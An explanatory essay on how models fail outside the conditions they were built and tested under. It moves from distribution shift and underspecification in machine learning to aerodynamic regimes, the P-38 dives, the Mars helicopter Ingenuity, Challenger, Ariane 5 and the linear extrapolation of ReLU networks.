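# Knowing the limits of a model before it fails: validity outside the range of training conditions

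## What a range of validity is, and why a good test score does not reveal it

A model is a rule that takes a description of a situation and returns a prediction. It can be a formula from physics, a line fitted to measurements or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. People build and check a model under some conditions and then use it under others, where it may work less well or not at all. Its range of validity is the set of conditions under which its error stays within a stated tolerance. The definition needs a tolerance because almost every model is slightly wrong everywhere.

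The textbook formula for the time of one full pendulum swing is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the strength of gravity. It ignores how far to the side the swing begins. For a swing that begins 23 degrees from the vertical, the calculated time is about 1% too short, and at 51 degrees it is about 5% too short. A user who accepts an error of 5% therefore has a range of validity more than twice as wide as a user who accepts 1%. The formula works for narrow swings because the force that pulls the pendulum back is then almost proportional to the angle. A range of conditions like this one, in which the same causes dominate and one simple description holds, is called a regime.

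A machine-learning model gets its rules from examples. Its training distribution is the population of cases those examples came from, including how often each kind occurs. A case that is absent from this population, or very rare in it, is out of distribution. Interpolation is prediction inside the region that the training data cover, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use.

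### New inputs and changed relations

Sometimes the inputs are new but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the training set contained no drawings. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where a covariate is an input variable.

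At other times the relation between input and output changes, so a familiar input has a different correct answer. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a cough with cold-like symptoms, which is little cause for worry in an ordinary year but suggested a coronavirus infection during the COVID-19 pandemic. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, call a changed relation concept shift, while Valdenegro-Toro classifies the cough example as label shift.

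Whether a relation has changed depends on what the model takes as input. Suppose someone times pendulums of many lengths on Earth and fits a curve that gives the period from the length alone. On the Moon, pendulums of the same lengths have periods about two and a half times as long, so the relation between length and period has changed. The textbook formula also takes g as an input, so it still holds on the Moon with a new value of g. According to Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, missing variables of this kind make changed relations common in tabular data such as census records. They note that in images, human labels stay consistent from one picture to the next, and new inputs are the more common problem.

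Real shifts mix the two. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, consider a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. To find the cause of such a drop, one can compare the relation in the two states only for kinds of people who live in both. Write R_W(x) for the model's average error in West Virginia on people with characteristics x, and R_M(x) for the same in Maryland. The rise in error is then the sum of three differences:

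- the average of R_W over the shared kinds of people, minus its average over West Virginia (familiar but difficult cases have become more frequent);
- the average of R_M − R_W over the shared kinds of people (the relation has changed);
- the average of R_M over Maryland, minus its average over the shared kinds of people (Maryland has people of kinds that were rare or absent in the training data).

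The split matters because each cause needs a different remedy. If difficult cases have become more frequent, reweighting the West Virginia records to resemble Maryland's population may be enough. If the relation between the inputs and the outcome has changed, the model may need new data from Maryland or an extra input variable that accounts for the difference. If Maryland has kinds of people unfamiliar to the model, the remedy is to survey those people.

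Outside the shared region, the data are not enough to determine whether the relation has changed. Chen and Xia prove that the usual measure of such a change can take any value where new inputs lie outside the region the training distribution covers, because that distribution does not define the old relation there. Their replacement measure pairs new inputs mostly with nearby old ones and compares the answers within each pair. This gives a definite value and a bound on the model's error, provided that the model's output and the error measure change only at a limited rate as their inputs change.

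### What a random held-out test measures

Developers usually check a learned model with a random split. They set aside some of the available cases at random, train the model on the rest and score it on the cases they set aside. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples. It also gives a fair estimate of the average error on future cases, as long as those cases come from the same distribution as the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a kind of contract about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) notes that the mathematical guarantees of statistical learning typically need the same assumption.

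A model can fail completely in a rare condition and still score well, because the test score is an average. If a dangerous condition makes up one case in a thousand, a random test set of 10,000 cases will contain about ten such cases. A model that gets all ten wrong loses a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

A test score may be almost uninformative about performance outside the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues measured this in one case by building 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye, using genetic data from the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that one can stand in for another, and the models differed only in which variant represented each correlated cluster. All the models did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more widely on participants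 whom the researchers classed as "non-British". The models' ranking on British test data barely predicted their ranking on the other group, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

D'Amour and colleagues call this situation underspecification. The training procedure could return many models with equally good test scores, and nothing in the procedure selects the one that will work under other conditions. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as a matter of definition, since a training objective computed on data from one distribution does not determine performance on others. Because a random split will not distinguish between such models, a developer can hold out a whole block of conditions instead.

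### Why data alone cannot settle what happens elsewhere

Three points on a graph can produce the same ambiguity. Let y be 1, 2 and 3 at x = 1, 2 and 3. The line y = x fits these data exactly. So does y = x + (x−1)(x−2)(x−3), because the added product is zero at all three points. At x = 4, the line gives 4 and the other curve gives 10. If we multiply the product by a constant c, the value at x = 4 becomes 4 + 6c, so we can choose c to get any value there and still fit the three points exactly. More data of the same kind would not remove the problem, because with a thousand points we could add a product of a thousand factors.

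The two curves also differ between the data points, so interpolation rests on an assumption too, but a wrong assumption produces a much smaller error there. The curves are never more than 0.39 apart between x = 1 and x = 3, whereas they are 504 apart at x = 10.

Any extrapolation therefore combines the data with an assumption from somewhere else. Engelke and colleagues point out that regions without data contain no information, so any statistical guarantee there needs additional assumptions. Flexible models such as neural networks are built on almost no assumptions about the process behind the data. This helps them interpolate but, the researchers argue, leads to arbitrary behaviour where data are missing. One can assume that the true curve is smooth, or that it is simple. Extreme value theory, the subject of their review, assumes that the far tail of a distribution approaches one of a small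 family of curves. A hydrologist can use this assumption and records of moderately large floods to estimate the chance of a flood larger than any on record.

A mechanism, meaning the causes that produce the output, is another source of assumptions. Someone who times only pendulum swings of less than 10 degrees will find the period constant to within 0.2%. With an ordinary stopwatch, a constant period fits the measurements as well as anything else. But the pull of gravity along the arc is proportional to the sine of the angle, and from this one can calculate, without timing any wide swings, that a swing of 60 degrees takes about 7% longer.

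Even when a model has the correct mechanism, its forecast can be uncertain if the data do not determine its parameters. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a simulated epidemic in which people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. The model has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early counts determine only this rate. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 per day with a D of 2 days. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 5% in the second. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, two parameter pairs that fitted the early data identically led to peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, even though the data were generated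 by the same equations used to fit them. Epidemiologists narrow the choice with other measurements, such as how the virus behaves in patients and how often people meet.

Prediction is harder still when it depends on a variable that never varied in the data. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls prediction along such a variable hyperpolation, as distinct from extrapolation along variables that did vary. In one of Ord's examples, scientists observe a wavy curve, cos√(x² + 400), along a single line and want to know what happens off the line. The new variable y may have no effect, in which case the curve continues sideways unchanged. Or 400 may be the square of a y that was 20 throughout, in which case the full surface is a circular ripple, cos√(x² + y²). Both surfaces match every observation, but at x = 0 and y = 0 the unchanged curve gives 0.41 and the ripple gives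 1. Ord prefers the ripple because it is simpler, which may well be a good reason but does not come from the observations.

### What counts as outside the data

It is easy to say where the data end for one variable, but with several variables, checking each one separately is not enough. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) describes a medical model trained on patients aged 25 to 60, among whom all the Hispanic patients were aged 30 to 40. A Hispanic patient aged 50 is within the overall age range, and the data include Hispanic patients, but they do not include that combination.

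The standard way to account for combinations is to use the convex hull. In two dimensions, this is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the data points. In general, it is the set of all weighted averages of the points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes how some engineers who use a fitted model to find the best design search only within this hull.

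Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this definition stops being useful once there are many variables. For example, the hull of two points in a plane is a line segment, and a third point will almost never fall exactly on it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about any data set with more variables than data points. Having more points than variables is often not enough either. Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points scattered evenly in a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of the old ones goes to 1 if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d old points, and to 0 if there are fewer. For 100 dimensions the formula gives about 11 trillion points, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

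Their tests on real images agree with the theorem. They took the 512 features that ResNet18, an image-recognition network, computes for each picture, and tested small random subsets of them. With 10 features, 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, lay inside the hull of about a million training images. With 20 features 26% did, and with 30 features 1%. They conclude that being outside the hull is no sign of failure, since such networks still classify images well.

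This seems to contradict Valdenegro-Toro, who writes that failure is "almost guaranteed" when a model extrapolates, but Valdenegro-Toro uses "extrapolates" for inputs that are dissimilar to the training set. An ordinary new photograph can be outside the hull and still be very similar to photographs inside it. Yousefzadeh and Cao also distinguish being outside the hull from being out of distribution, and recommend asking how far outside an input is, and in which direction. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that ordinary test images lie outside the hull of the training images. Shuffling the pixels of all the images leaves the test images outside the hull, but orders of magnitude farther from it.

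Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replies most directly to Balestriero and colleagues, arguing in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that they measured the hull in the wrong space. Bonnasse-Gahot could compress the activity of the 128 units in the networks' last hidden layer to 8 or even 4 numbers, then reconstruct it with no loss of classification accuracy. In that smaller space, the vast majority of test images lie inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can make points appear to lie inside the hull when they do not. No corner of a high-dimensional cube lies in the hull of the others, but they showed that common methods for plotting such data in two dimensions place many corners inside. The accuracy check partly addresses this concern by showing that the compressed numbers keep the information the classifier needs, although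 the networks were small and the images simple.

The two sides differ less in practice than their titles suggest, because neither finds that the hull predicts errors. When Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the network's activity to 16 numbers, about half the test images fell outside the hull, so they could be compared with those inside. Distance to the nearest training example was the main predictor of whether the network would classify an image correctly. Knowing whether the image was inside the hull improved the prediction only slightly, and not reliably.

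Distance is difficult to define because someone has to decide which differences count. A red pendulum and an otherwise identical black one are far apart if the measure includes colour, but the distance between them is zero if it includes only properties that affect the period.

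## Flight away from sea level: how a working model fails and how its mechanism shows where

Air density hardly changes for a pilot who flies only near sea level. Suppose this pilot wants to know the slowest speed at which an aircraft can stay in level flight. A wing produces more lift when it meets the air at a steeper angle, up to about 15 degrees. Beyond that angle the wing stalls, meaning that the air stops following its upper surface and the lift drops. The stall speed is the lowest speed at which a wing held just below that angle can carry the aircraft's weight.

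The pilot measures the greatest lift available at several speeds and finds that it equals kv² newtons, where v is the speed in metres per second and k is 25 for this aircraft. The aircraft weighs 90,000 newtons, so its stall speed is √(90,000/25), or 60 m/s. Further flights at low level agree with the rule.

The mechanism gives a longer formula, lift = ½ρv²SC_L, where ρ is the air density, S is the wing area and C_L is the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The pilot's constant k is therefore ½ρSC_L. S is fixed and C_L is nearly the same at every stall, but the density falls with height. The Engineering ToolBox's *U.S. Standard Atmosphere*, a table of average conditions, gives 1.225 kg/m³ at sea level, 1.112 at 1 km and 1.007 at 2 km. Below 300 metres the density varies by only about 3% in steady weather, which a pilot could easily mistake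 for measurement error.

At 11 km, where airliners cruise, the density is about 0.364 kg/m³. The value of k there is 7.4, and the stall speed is 60 × √(1.225/0.364), or about 110 m/s. At 70 m/s the pilot's rule gives 122,500 newtons of lift, well above the aircraft's weight, but the wing would produce only 36,400. The rule's error grows gradually with altitude. The true stall speed is 63 m/s at 1 km and 66 m/s at 2 km, so a pilot who accepts an error of 5% can use the rule up to about 1 km.

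More flights near the coast would not have revealed this limit, although flights during a heatwave might have given a hint, since air at 35°C is about 6% less dense than air at 15°C. The longer formula reveals the limit without any flights at altitude, because it shows that k includes the air density. A barometer and a thermometer carried up a mountain are enough to show that this density falls with altitude.

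### Why the airspeed dial stays valid

An airspeed indicator uses a forward-facing tube to catch the oncoming air, and measures how far the pressure in the tube exceeds the pressure of the surrounding air. In slow flight this excess equals ½ρv², where ρ is the air density and v is the aircraft's speed through the air. The dial converts the excess to a speed by assuming the sea-level density of 1.225 kg/m³. At 11 km the air is thinner, so the indicator shows 60 m/s when the aircraft is flying at 110 m/s.

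The dial is wrong about the speed by almost half, but it is still a correct guide to stalling. The lift is ½ρv² multiplied by SC_L, so the wing always stalls at the same value of ½ρv², which is about 2,200 pascals for this aircraft. The pressure in the tube depends on density and speed in the same combination, so "keep the dial above 60" is a valid rule at any height where the formula holds. A rule based on the true speed, "keep the speed above 60 m/s", is valid only near the ground.

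The dial also has a limit at high speed, where the air in the tube is compressed and the excess pressure becomes larger than ½ρv². The difference depends on the Mach number, the speed divided by the speed of sound, and is about 2% at Mach 0.3 and 13% at Mach 0.7. Anderson, in *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier*, describes an early mistake of this kind. In 1918 the engineers Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales built the first high-speed wind tunnel in the United States, then used the slow-flight formula to convert their pressure readings. The lift and drag coefficients they reported for the highest speeds were about 10% too low.

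### A correction that becomes infinite

The lift formula with a constant C_L also holds only at low speeds. NASA's *A Wartime Necessity* (2024), a history of aeronautical research in the Second World War, traces the square law to Edme Mariotte, who found in 1673 that the force of the air on a moving object grows with the square of its speed. By 1742 Benjamin Robins had observed, without knowing the cause, that near the speed of sound the drag on artillery projectiles grows with the cube of the speed instead.

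In the 1920s Ludwig Prandtl and Hermann Glauert independently derived a correction for the compression of air. It multiplies the slow-flight lift coefficient by 1/√(1−M²), where M is the Mach number. At Mach 1 the factor is infinite. No wing can produce infinite lift, so we can tell from the formula alone that the correction must fail somewhere below the speed of sound.

The derivation also gives an earlier warning. It treats the wing as a small disturbance in the air and neglects a term that is small in slow flight. If the air near the wing moves 10% faster than the aircraft, the neglected term is about 0.24M², while the retained term is 1−M².

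| Mach number | Factor on the lift coefficient | Neglected term as a share of the term kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 102% |

By Mach 0.9 the neglected term is as large as the one kept, so the result is no longer an approximation to anything.

On a real wing, the model can fail at an even lower speed. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so it can reach the speed of sound there while the aircraft is flying slower than that. The flight Mach number at which this first happens is the critical Mach number. To estimate it, an engineer scales up the pressure drop on the wing with the Prandtl–Glauert factor and finds the Mach number at which the fastest air becomes sonic. If the fastest air moves 25% faster than the aircraft in slow flight, the critical Mach number is about 0.70. If it moves 41% faster, as it might over a thicker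 wing, the critical Mach number is about 0.61.

Somewhat above the critical Mach number, a shock wave (a very thin layer in which the pressure jumps) makes the air separate from the wing. Lift then falls and drag rises steeply. For one wing that Caldwell and Fales tested, the lift collapsed at about 350 miles per hour, or roughly Mach 0.46. At that speed, the Prandtl–Glauert factor of 1.13 predicts a small rise in lift. The formula cannot predict the collapse because its derivation assumes that the air follows the surface. John Stack, an engineer at NASA's predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), concluded in 1933 that the available theory was accurate enough only below the speed at which the flow breaks down.

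Even specialists found the cause hard to accept. When Stack and Eastman Jacobs photographed shock waves in air that approached a test object at only about 0.6 times the speed of sound, the NACA's leading theorist, Theodore Theodorsen, called them an optical illusion because the stream was slower than sound. The stream as a whole was slower, but the air beside the object was moving faster than sound.

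### The dives of the P-38

The Lockheed P-38, an American fighter of the Second World War, was the first aircraft to run into serious trouble from these effects. Its designer, Kelly Johnson, knew the research and cited two NACA reports in the proposal to the Army. Thinner wings have higher critical Mach numbers, so Johnson chose wing sections with a thickness of 16% and 12% of their front-to-back width, compared with 18% on an earlier Lockheed aircraft. His colleague Phil Coleman calculated how the extra drag would change the path of a dive. According to NASA, the drag rose steeply, and the design had allowed for it.

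The P-38's design had not allowed for what would happen at the tail. In test dives that began in the summer of 1941, some pilots could not pull out beyond a certain speed, however hard they pulled on the stick. One compared it to a stick set in concrete, according to NASA's account of the flight tests. The test pilot Ralph Virden died in one of these dives that November.

A few weeks later the NACA put a one-sixth-scale model of the aircraft into a wind tunnel that could reach Mach 0.75, and Stack worked out the cause. Shock waves on the wing reduced its lift. With less lift, the wing pushed less air downward, so the air behind it met the tail at a steeper angle from below. This increased the tail's lift, raising the tail and pushing the nose further down. According to Vintage Aviation News' *Flight Test Files*, the sudden change began at Mach 0.65. The remedy was a small flap under the wing,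 about a third of the way back from its front edge, which maintained the wing's lift and therefore the downward flow of air to the tail.

*The Problem of Longitudinal Stability and Control at High Speeds* (Hood and Allen, 1943) explained why the normal controls were not enough. The elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose, was about as effective at Mach 0.725, the highest speed tested, as at lower speeds. But the aircraft now resisted any change in its angle far more strongly, and the angle at which it settled had shifted towards a dive, so the pilot needed more force than the elevator could supply.

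The limit on Mach number matters only above a certain height. Hood and Allen calculated the dives of an imagined aircraft whose controls remain adequate up to Mach 0.78. Below 8,500 feet (2,600 metres), drag would keep it under that speed even in the steepest dive. If it began a vertical dive at 400 miles per hour, it would have to start above 20,000 feet (6,100 metres) to exceed Mach 0.78. Tests confined to low heights would therefore never have revealed the problem with the controls.

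The same calculation explains some strange recoveries. As a diving aircraft descends, denser air slows it and warmer air raises the speed of sound, so its Mach number falls. Several aircraft that had not responded to the controls at high altitude suddenly came out of their dives lower down, while the pilot was still pulling hard on the stick. Some pulled up so violently that the pilot blacked out or the structure failed.

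### Three causes of failure

These failures have different causes and have to be found in different ways. The pilot's rule fails at height because its constant contains a variable that hardly changed in the data. The data barely show this, so the pilot has to ask which physical quantities the constant stands for. The Prandtl–Glauert correction is an approximation that fails when used too far outside the conditions it assumes. Its error grows gradually, and an engineer can estimate it from the terms left out. The dive problem began when the aircraft crossed a threshold and a new process, the shock wave, became dominant. Good agreement below a threshold is little evidence that a model works above it, so the engineer has to know that the new process exists and roughly where it starts.

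The causes can also act together. Suppose the aircraft with a stall speed of 60 m/s at sea level should not exceed Mach 0.7. At sea level it can fly at 60 to about 238 m/s. At 11 km, where the stall speed is higher and the speed of sound is lower, the range is 110 to about 207 m/s. At about 19 km the two limits meet, and the aircraft has no safe speed. The actual ceiling would be lower, because the maximum lift coefficient usually falls as the Mach number rises. A pilot who knew only one of the two limits would see no reason for a ceiling at that height.

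### Dimensionless numbers as labels of regimes

Mach number is a better label for an aircraft's regime than speed because it has no units and compares two speeds that have opposing effects in the mechanism, that of the aircraft and that of pressure changes travelling through the air. Speed alone does not determine the regime, since an aircraft flying at 200 m/s is at Mach 0.59 at sea level and Mach 0.68 at 11 km.

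The Reynolds number, ρvL/μ, compares the momentum of the air with its internal friction. L is a typical length, such as the width of the wing from front to back, and μ is the viscosity of the air. At low Reynolds numbers, friction affects a thick layer of air around the wing, and wing shapes that work well on airliners perform poorly. The Knudsen number is the average distance a molecule travels between collisions, divided by L. When it is below about 0.01, engineers can treat air as a continuous fluid. Well above that, they have to account for the impacts of individual molecules.

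Two flows around objects of the same shape have nearly the same lift and drag coefficients if their Reynolds, Mach and Knudsen numbers match, even if the objects differ greatly in size, so tests on small models can be informative about full-sized aircraft. Comparing these numbers is also one way to decide which differences count when measuring how far a new case lies from the data. For a wing that measures 2 metres from front to back, the density falls by 70% between a stall at sea level and one at 11 km, but the Reynolds number only goes from about 8 million to 6 million and the Mach number from 0.18 to 0.37. The Knudsen number stays below one in a million. All three remain in the same regimes, so the lift formula needs only a new value of ρ. At a height of 100 km, molecules travel about 14 cm between collisions. The same wing's Knudsen number is then about 0.07, and the formulas for a continuous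 fluid are no longer reliable.

### A helicopter for Mars

*Mars Helicopter Technology Demonstrator* (Balaram, Canham and colleagues, 2018) describes the design of the small helicopter that NASA later named Ingenuity. The Martian atmosphere is 1–2% as dense as Earth's at sea level, and gravity is 38% as strong. At the density the engineers used in their tests, 0.0175 kg/m³, the lift formula implies that a given rotor blade must move about five times as fast as on Earth to carry the same mass. But sound travels only about 72% as fast on Mars as on Earth, according to *Hover Performance of a Small-Scale Helicopter Rotor for Flying on Mars*, which notes that a small Martian rotor combines Mach numbers above 0.4 with Reynolds numbers that can fall below 5,000. Balaram and colleagues had no measurements of wing sections for this combination, so they calculated the lift and drag from the equations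 of fluid flow.

The engineers kept the speed of the blade tips at or below Mach 0.6, far enough below the speed of sound that results at room temperature could stand in for results in the cold of Mars. In May 2016 a full-sized prototype flew in a chamber filled with thin carbon dioxide. Its power supply and computers stayed on the ground because the rotor could not have lifted them under Earth's gravity.

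Thin air also changes how a helicopter responds to its controls. Rotor blades bend up and down as they turn, and on Earth the air damps this motion quickly. On Mars the damping is weak, so a control system could make the oscillation grow. The engineers therefore made the blades unusually stiff, which raised the bending frequency to about 80–90 cycles per second, too fast to interfere with the controls. The stiffer blades also made the helicopter more sensitive to gusts.

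Engineers learned some of this only through testing. According to slides by engineers at Caltech (2021), a chamber test in December 2014 showed that stability and control differ in Mars-like air. Balaram and colleagues write that their simulations were not reliable enough to be the only basis for the control system. When they measured how the actual vehicle responded in the chamber, they found it more sensitive than expected to air flowing across the rotor. It also had negative damping in roll and pitch, so small tilting motions tended to grow. Ingenuity is good evidence that engineers can design for conditions in which nobody has flown, if they can reproduce the most important ones on the ground.

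Ingenuity first flew on Mars in April 2021. Engineers had tested the helicopter for air at 1.2% of Earth's density, but within months they expected the seasonal change to lower the density to 1%, as Fierce Sensors' *Ingenuity pilot shows how thin Martian atmosphere affects its flight* reports. Lift is proportional to the density and to the square of the rotor speed, so keeping the same lift would require raising the usual 2,537 revolutions per minute by a factor of √1.2, to about 2,780. The team tried 2,800 on the ground. According to Mars Daily's *Flying On Mars is getting harder and harder*, that speed combined with wind and forward motion could bring the blade tips to nearly Mach 0.8. Ingenuity flew at 2,700, and NASA states that the team never went higher in flight, to keep the blade tips safely below the speed of sound even in a gust. A seasonal model of the density then helped the team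 choose when to return to the original speed, as JPL's *Mars Atmosphere Density Model* (2022) describes.

### Challenger

Engineers sometimes know that a case lies outside their experience and have to decide what to conclude from that. On the evening of 27 January 1986, staff of NASA and of Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, discussed the launch of *Challenger* planned for the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the boosters, which had been at 53 to 81°F (12 to 27°C) at earlier launches. The forecast was 31°F (−1°C), 22 Fahrenheit degrees below that range.

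The participants looked at a plot of the seven flights on which heat had damaged O-rings. Because damage appeared at both low and high temperatures, they concluded the flight record gave no evidence of a temperature effect. But the plot left out the flights without damage, all of which were at 66°F or above. With those flights included, it would have shown damage on all four launches below 65°F, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. In *Challenger*, Cherry asks whether the participants would have read even the incomplete plot correctly if its warmest flight had had one damaged ring instead of two.

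Some participants wanted to wait until the temperature was above 53°F, which would have kept the launch inside the tested range. Morton Thiokol recommended launching. A joint in the right-hand booster leaked hot gas, the shuttle broke apart and its seven crew members died.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, reanalysed the 23 earlier flights using logistic regression, which assumes that each additional degree of temperature multiplies the odds of damage by the same factor. They found strong evidence that cold increased the damage. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

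The 13% is an extrapolation, since no flight had tested whether the fitted curve continues below 53°F. The night before the launch, Morton Thiokol told NASA in a message that cold O-rings are harder and that harder rings take longer to seat, meaning to settle into position and close the joint. This mechanism doesn't give a probability, but it was a separate, physical reason to expect worse sealing at 31°F than at 53°F, and the participants had no test at 31°F that could outweigh it. In the same message, Thiokol nevertheless described the temperature data as inconclusive. Inconclusive data would have been a good reason to doubt any precise forecast, but not evidence that the joint would hold.

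### Ariane 5

In software, a threshold can be an exact number. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to navigation software carried over from Ariane 4. The software converted a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, whose largest possible value is 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit. The navigation computer shut down, as its specification required after any error. The backup computer, running the same software, had already failed in the same way. The main computer treated the error data as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

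The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it had allowed a quick restart after a late pause in the countdown. The engineers had looked for variables that might overflow and found seven. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those three in range. For the velocity variable, this was true on Ariane 4's path but not on Ariane 5's.

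Engineers could have predicted the failure from the code and planned trajectory they already had. When investigators later ran the software with data from the actual flight, it failed in the same way. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

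### What good theory still missed

These cases suggest that understanding a mechanism is not enough to know where a model will fail. Johnson understood the wing of the P-38 well enough to delay the shock waves and plan for the drag, but the failure came from the wing's effect on the tail, which no study of a wing alone could reveal. Hood and Allen knew about that effect and still thought they knew too little to give general design rules. They wrote that the only safe procedure was to test a model of every prototype in a high-speed wind tunnel before anyone dived the aircraft above the wing's critical Mach number. Flight tests that raise the speed in small steps serve a similar purpose.

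In each case the understanding was incomplete, and a full account of the P-38 would have included its tail. That defends the claim but gives little help in advance, because engineers cannot easily tell that an account is incomplete before something fails. The mechanism of one part gives a limit only for that part, and the machine may first reach a limit in a part that nobody is worried about. Ingenuity's engineers watched air density and blade-tip speed for 72 flights, but the last flight, in January 2024, ended in a crash for a different reason. The helicopter navigated by tracking ground features with a camera, and SpaceNews reports that the engineers blamed terrain with too few visible features, possibly combined with steep slopes.

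The Ariane failure calls for a different remedy, since the engineers had the knowledge they needed but did not apply it to the new rocket. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every assumption in their code about the values it receives and check each one against the restrictions on the equipment. It also argued that a "declaration of limitation" should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. For the navigation unit, engineers would have needed only one line, giving the largest value the velocity variable could take, to compare with the planned trajectory.

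## What neural networks do outside their training range

A trained neural network comes with no stated range of validity. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not represent named quantities like velocity or air density, so nobody can look up the largest value each input may take. But its architecture, the fixed arrangement of operations that uses those weights, determines what kind of curve the network follows outside its training range.

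### Straight lines that never end

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input, its graph is a line that bends once. A network combines many ReLUs, so its graph is made of connected straight segments or, with several inputs, connected flat pieces.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the outermost linear pieces of a ReLU network extend infinitely far. The number of pieces is finite, and each one is convex, so a straight path that leaves a piece can never enter it again. A straight path out from the origin therefore crosses a finite number of borders, and after the last one the output follows a single linear formula.

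*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network trained on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of about 6 at x = 3, so the network continues roughly as 6x − 9. At x = 4 this gives 15 instead of 16, an error many users would accept. At x = 30 it gives 171 instead of 900.

The shape of a network's output outside its training range depends on the type of unit it uses. Sigmoid units level off at both ends, and when Rocha and colleagues fitted the same curve with them, the network's output flattened at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, smooth relatives of the ReLU that are common in language models, gave nearly straight lines again. At x = 200, the GELU network returned about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

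A finite number of pieces means that a ReLU network becomes linear eventually, but not that this happens near the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, supply a rate. Let f be the network's prediction, v any direction from the origin, and tv the point reached after going a distance t in that direction. Their Theorem 1 concerns the slope over a further step h:

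[f((t+h)v) − f(tv)] / h

As t grows, this slope approaches a constant that depends on v and the training data, and the difference between the slope and that constant shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of 1/t.

The proof covers two-layer networks trained to minimise squared error. It also assumes the "neural tangent kernel regime", in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale and learns in infinitely small steps. No real network meets these conditions, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Outside the training range, a straight line along each direction accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

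If the true function is linear, a network that continues in a straight line has the right shape but may have the wrong slope. Theorem 2 shows that, under the same training assumptions, the network approaches the true function everywhere as the number of examples grows if the training region contains a connected set with points in every direction from the origin. A square centred on the origin meets this condition, but a square in which both inputs are always positive does not.

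Ordinary linear regression needs less varied training data than a ReLU network, because it assumes one slope throughout. A ReLU network can have different slopes on the two sides of the origin, as |x| does, so data from one side do not determine the slope on the other. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, errors outside the training data were much larger when one input was constant during training, as air density nearly was for the pilot at sea level.

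### Building the curve into the architecture

A designer can sometimes supply the nonlinear step, so that the network has to learn only linear ones. Xu and colleagues tested this with graph neural networks, which work on points joined by links and repeatedly update each point from its neighbours. One task was to find the length of the shortest path to a point u. A standard algorithm repeats the update

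d(u) = the minimum over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v,u)],

where d is the shortest distance found so far and w is the length of a link. Most graph networks add up the messages from the neighbours, so their learned parts would have to imitate the minimum, which is not linear. If the designer replaces the sum with a minimum, the learned parts only have to add two numbers.

The networks with a built-in minimum did much better on graphs with unseen sizes, structures and link lengths. The built-in minimum made less difference inside the training range, so a test on familiar graphs would have been little help in predicting which design would extrapolate.

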